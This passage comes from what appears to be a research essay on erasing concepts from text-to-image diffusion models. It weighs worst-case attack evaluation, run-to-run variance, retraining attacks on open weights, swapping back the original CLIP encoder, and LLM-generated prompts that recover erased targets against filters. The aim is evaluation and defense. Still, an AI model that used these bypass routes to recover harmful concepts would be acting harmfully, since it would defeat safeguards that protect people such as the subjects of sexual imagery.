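With $p = 2\%$, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of generating the target at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, $p$ would have to be about 0.05%, and a test on 142 prompts cannot confirm a rate that low. For a concept where a single image does serious harm, the developer should report, at each strength, how many attempts or GPU-hours the first success took.

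Attack results vary from run to run. Xue and colleagues tested the erasure of Picasso's style in two experiments, apparently with the same settings. Four of ten strategies worked in one experiment and one of ten in the other. That gap is as large as many of the differences between 200 and 500 epochs in their single-concept results. Telling whether a higher strength helped therefore requires repeating the attack with different random starts and generating images from several seeds.

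### Open weights or a filtered interface

How strict the limit should be depends on what outsiders can do with the model. The case for worst-case selection is strongest when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't withdraw or patch them later and anyone can run every attack in the set.

But an attacker with the weights can also train the concept back in, which restored the target in 61% to 100% of images in the audit by Shi and colleagues. If $\mathcal{A}$ includes further training, probably no useful setting meets a strict limit. A developer who applies the worst-case rule to open weights therefore has to leave retraining out of $\mathcal{A}$ and say so, as *TEA* does. With robust erasure, an attacker then has to run a training job with pictures of the target to recover the concept, rather than just write a prompt. That is worth some collateral damage if the original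 model is private. If the original is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, determined attackers will use it instead, and a mild setting is enough to stop accidental output.

The location of the edit also matters for open models. AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and HiRM change the text encoder, and the original CLIP encoder is public. HiRM can be applied to another model by swapping in the edited encoder, and a user can just as easily swap the original back. Lee and colleagues say HiRM is intended for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

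When a model is served through an interface, users can change only the prompt, and the provider can filter both prompts and images. Yin and colleagues object that filters leave the model's knowledge intact and that users can get around them. This is a good reason to combine filters with erasure, but not to choose the harshest erasure setting.

Prompts alone can still often recover the erased concept after a mild edit. On the models that Xue and colleagues trained with ESD for 200 epochs, prompts written directly by GPT-5 produced the target in 12.6% of images on average. Another language-model method generated prompts that refer to the target by related expressions, and these produced it in 37.5%. Their rate was 94% for airplanes, 38% for nudity and 0% for Mickey Mouse.

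Suppose an image filter catches 95% of the target images that the model still generates. At a leak rate of 38%, about 1.9% of attempts would still deliver the target, and a user who made 20 attempts would succeed about a third of the time. That may be acceptable for a trademarked character, but it isn't for sexual images of real people. The estimate assumes that the filter misses images at random, but an adaptive user will look for images the filter tends to miss. The provider should therefore attack the model and its filters together, through the interface, at each strength it is considering. A milder setting is justified if the combined system stays within the leakage budget, but only while the weights stay private.
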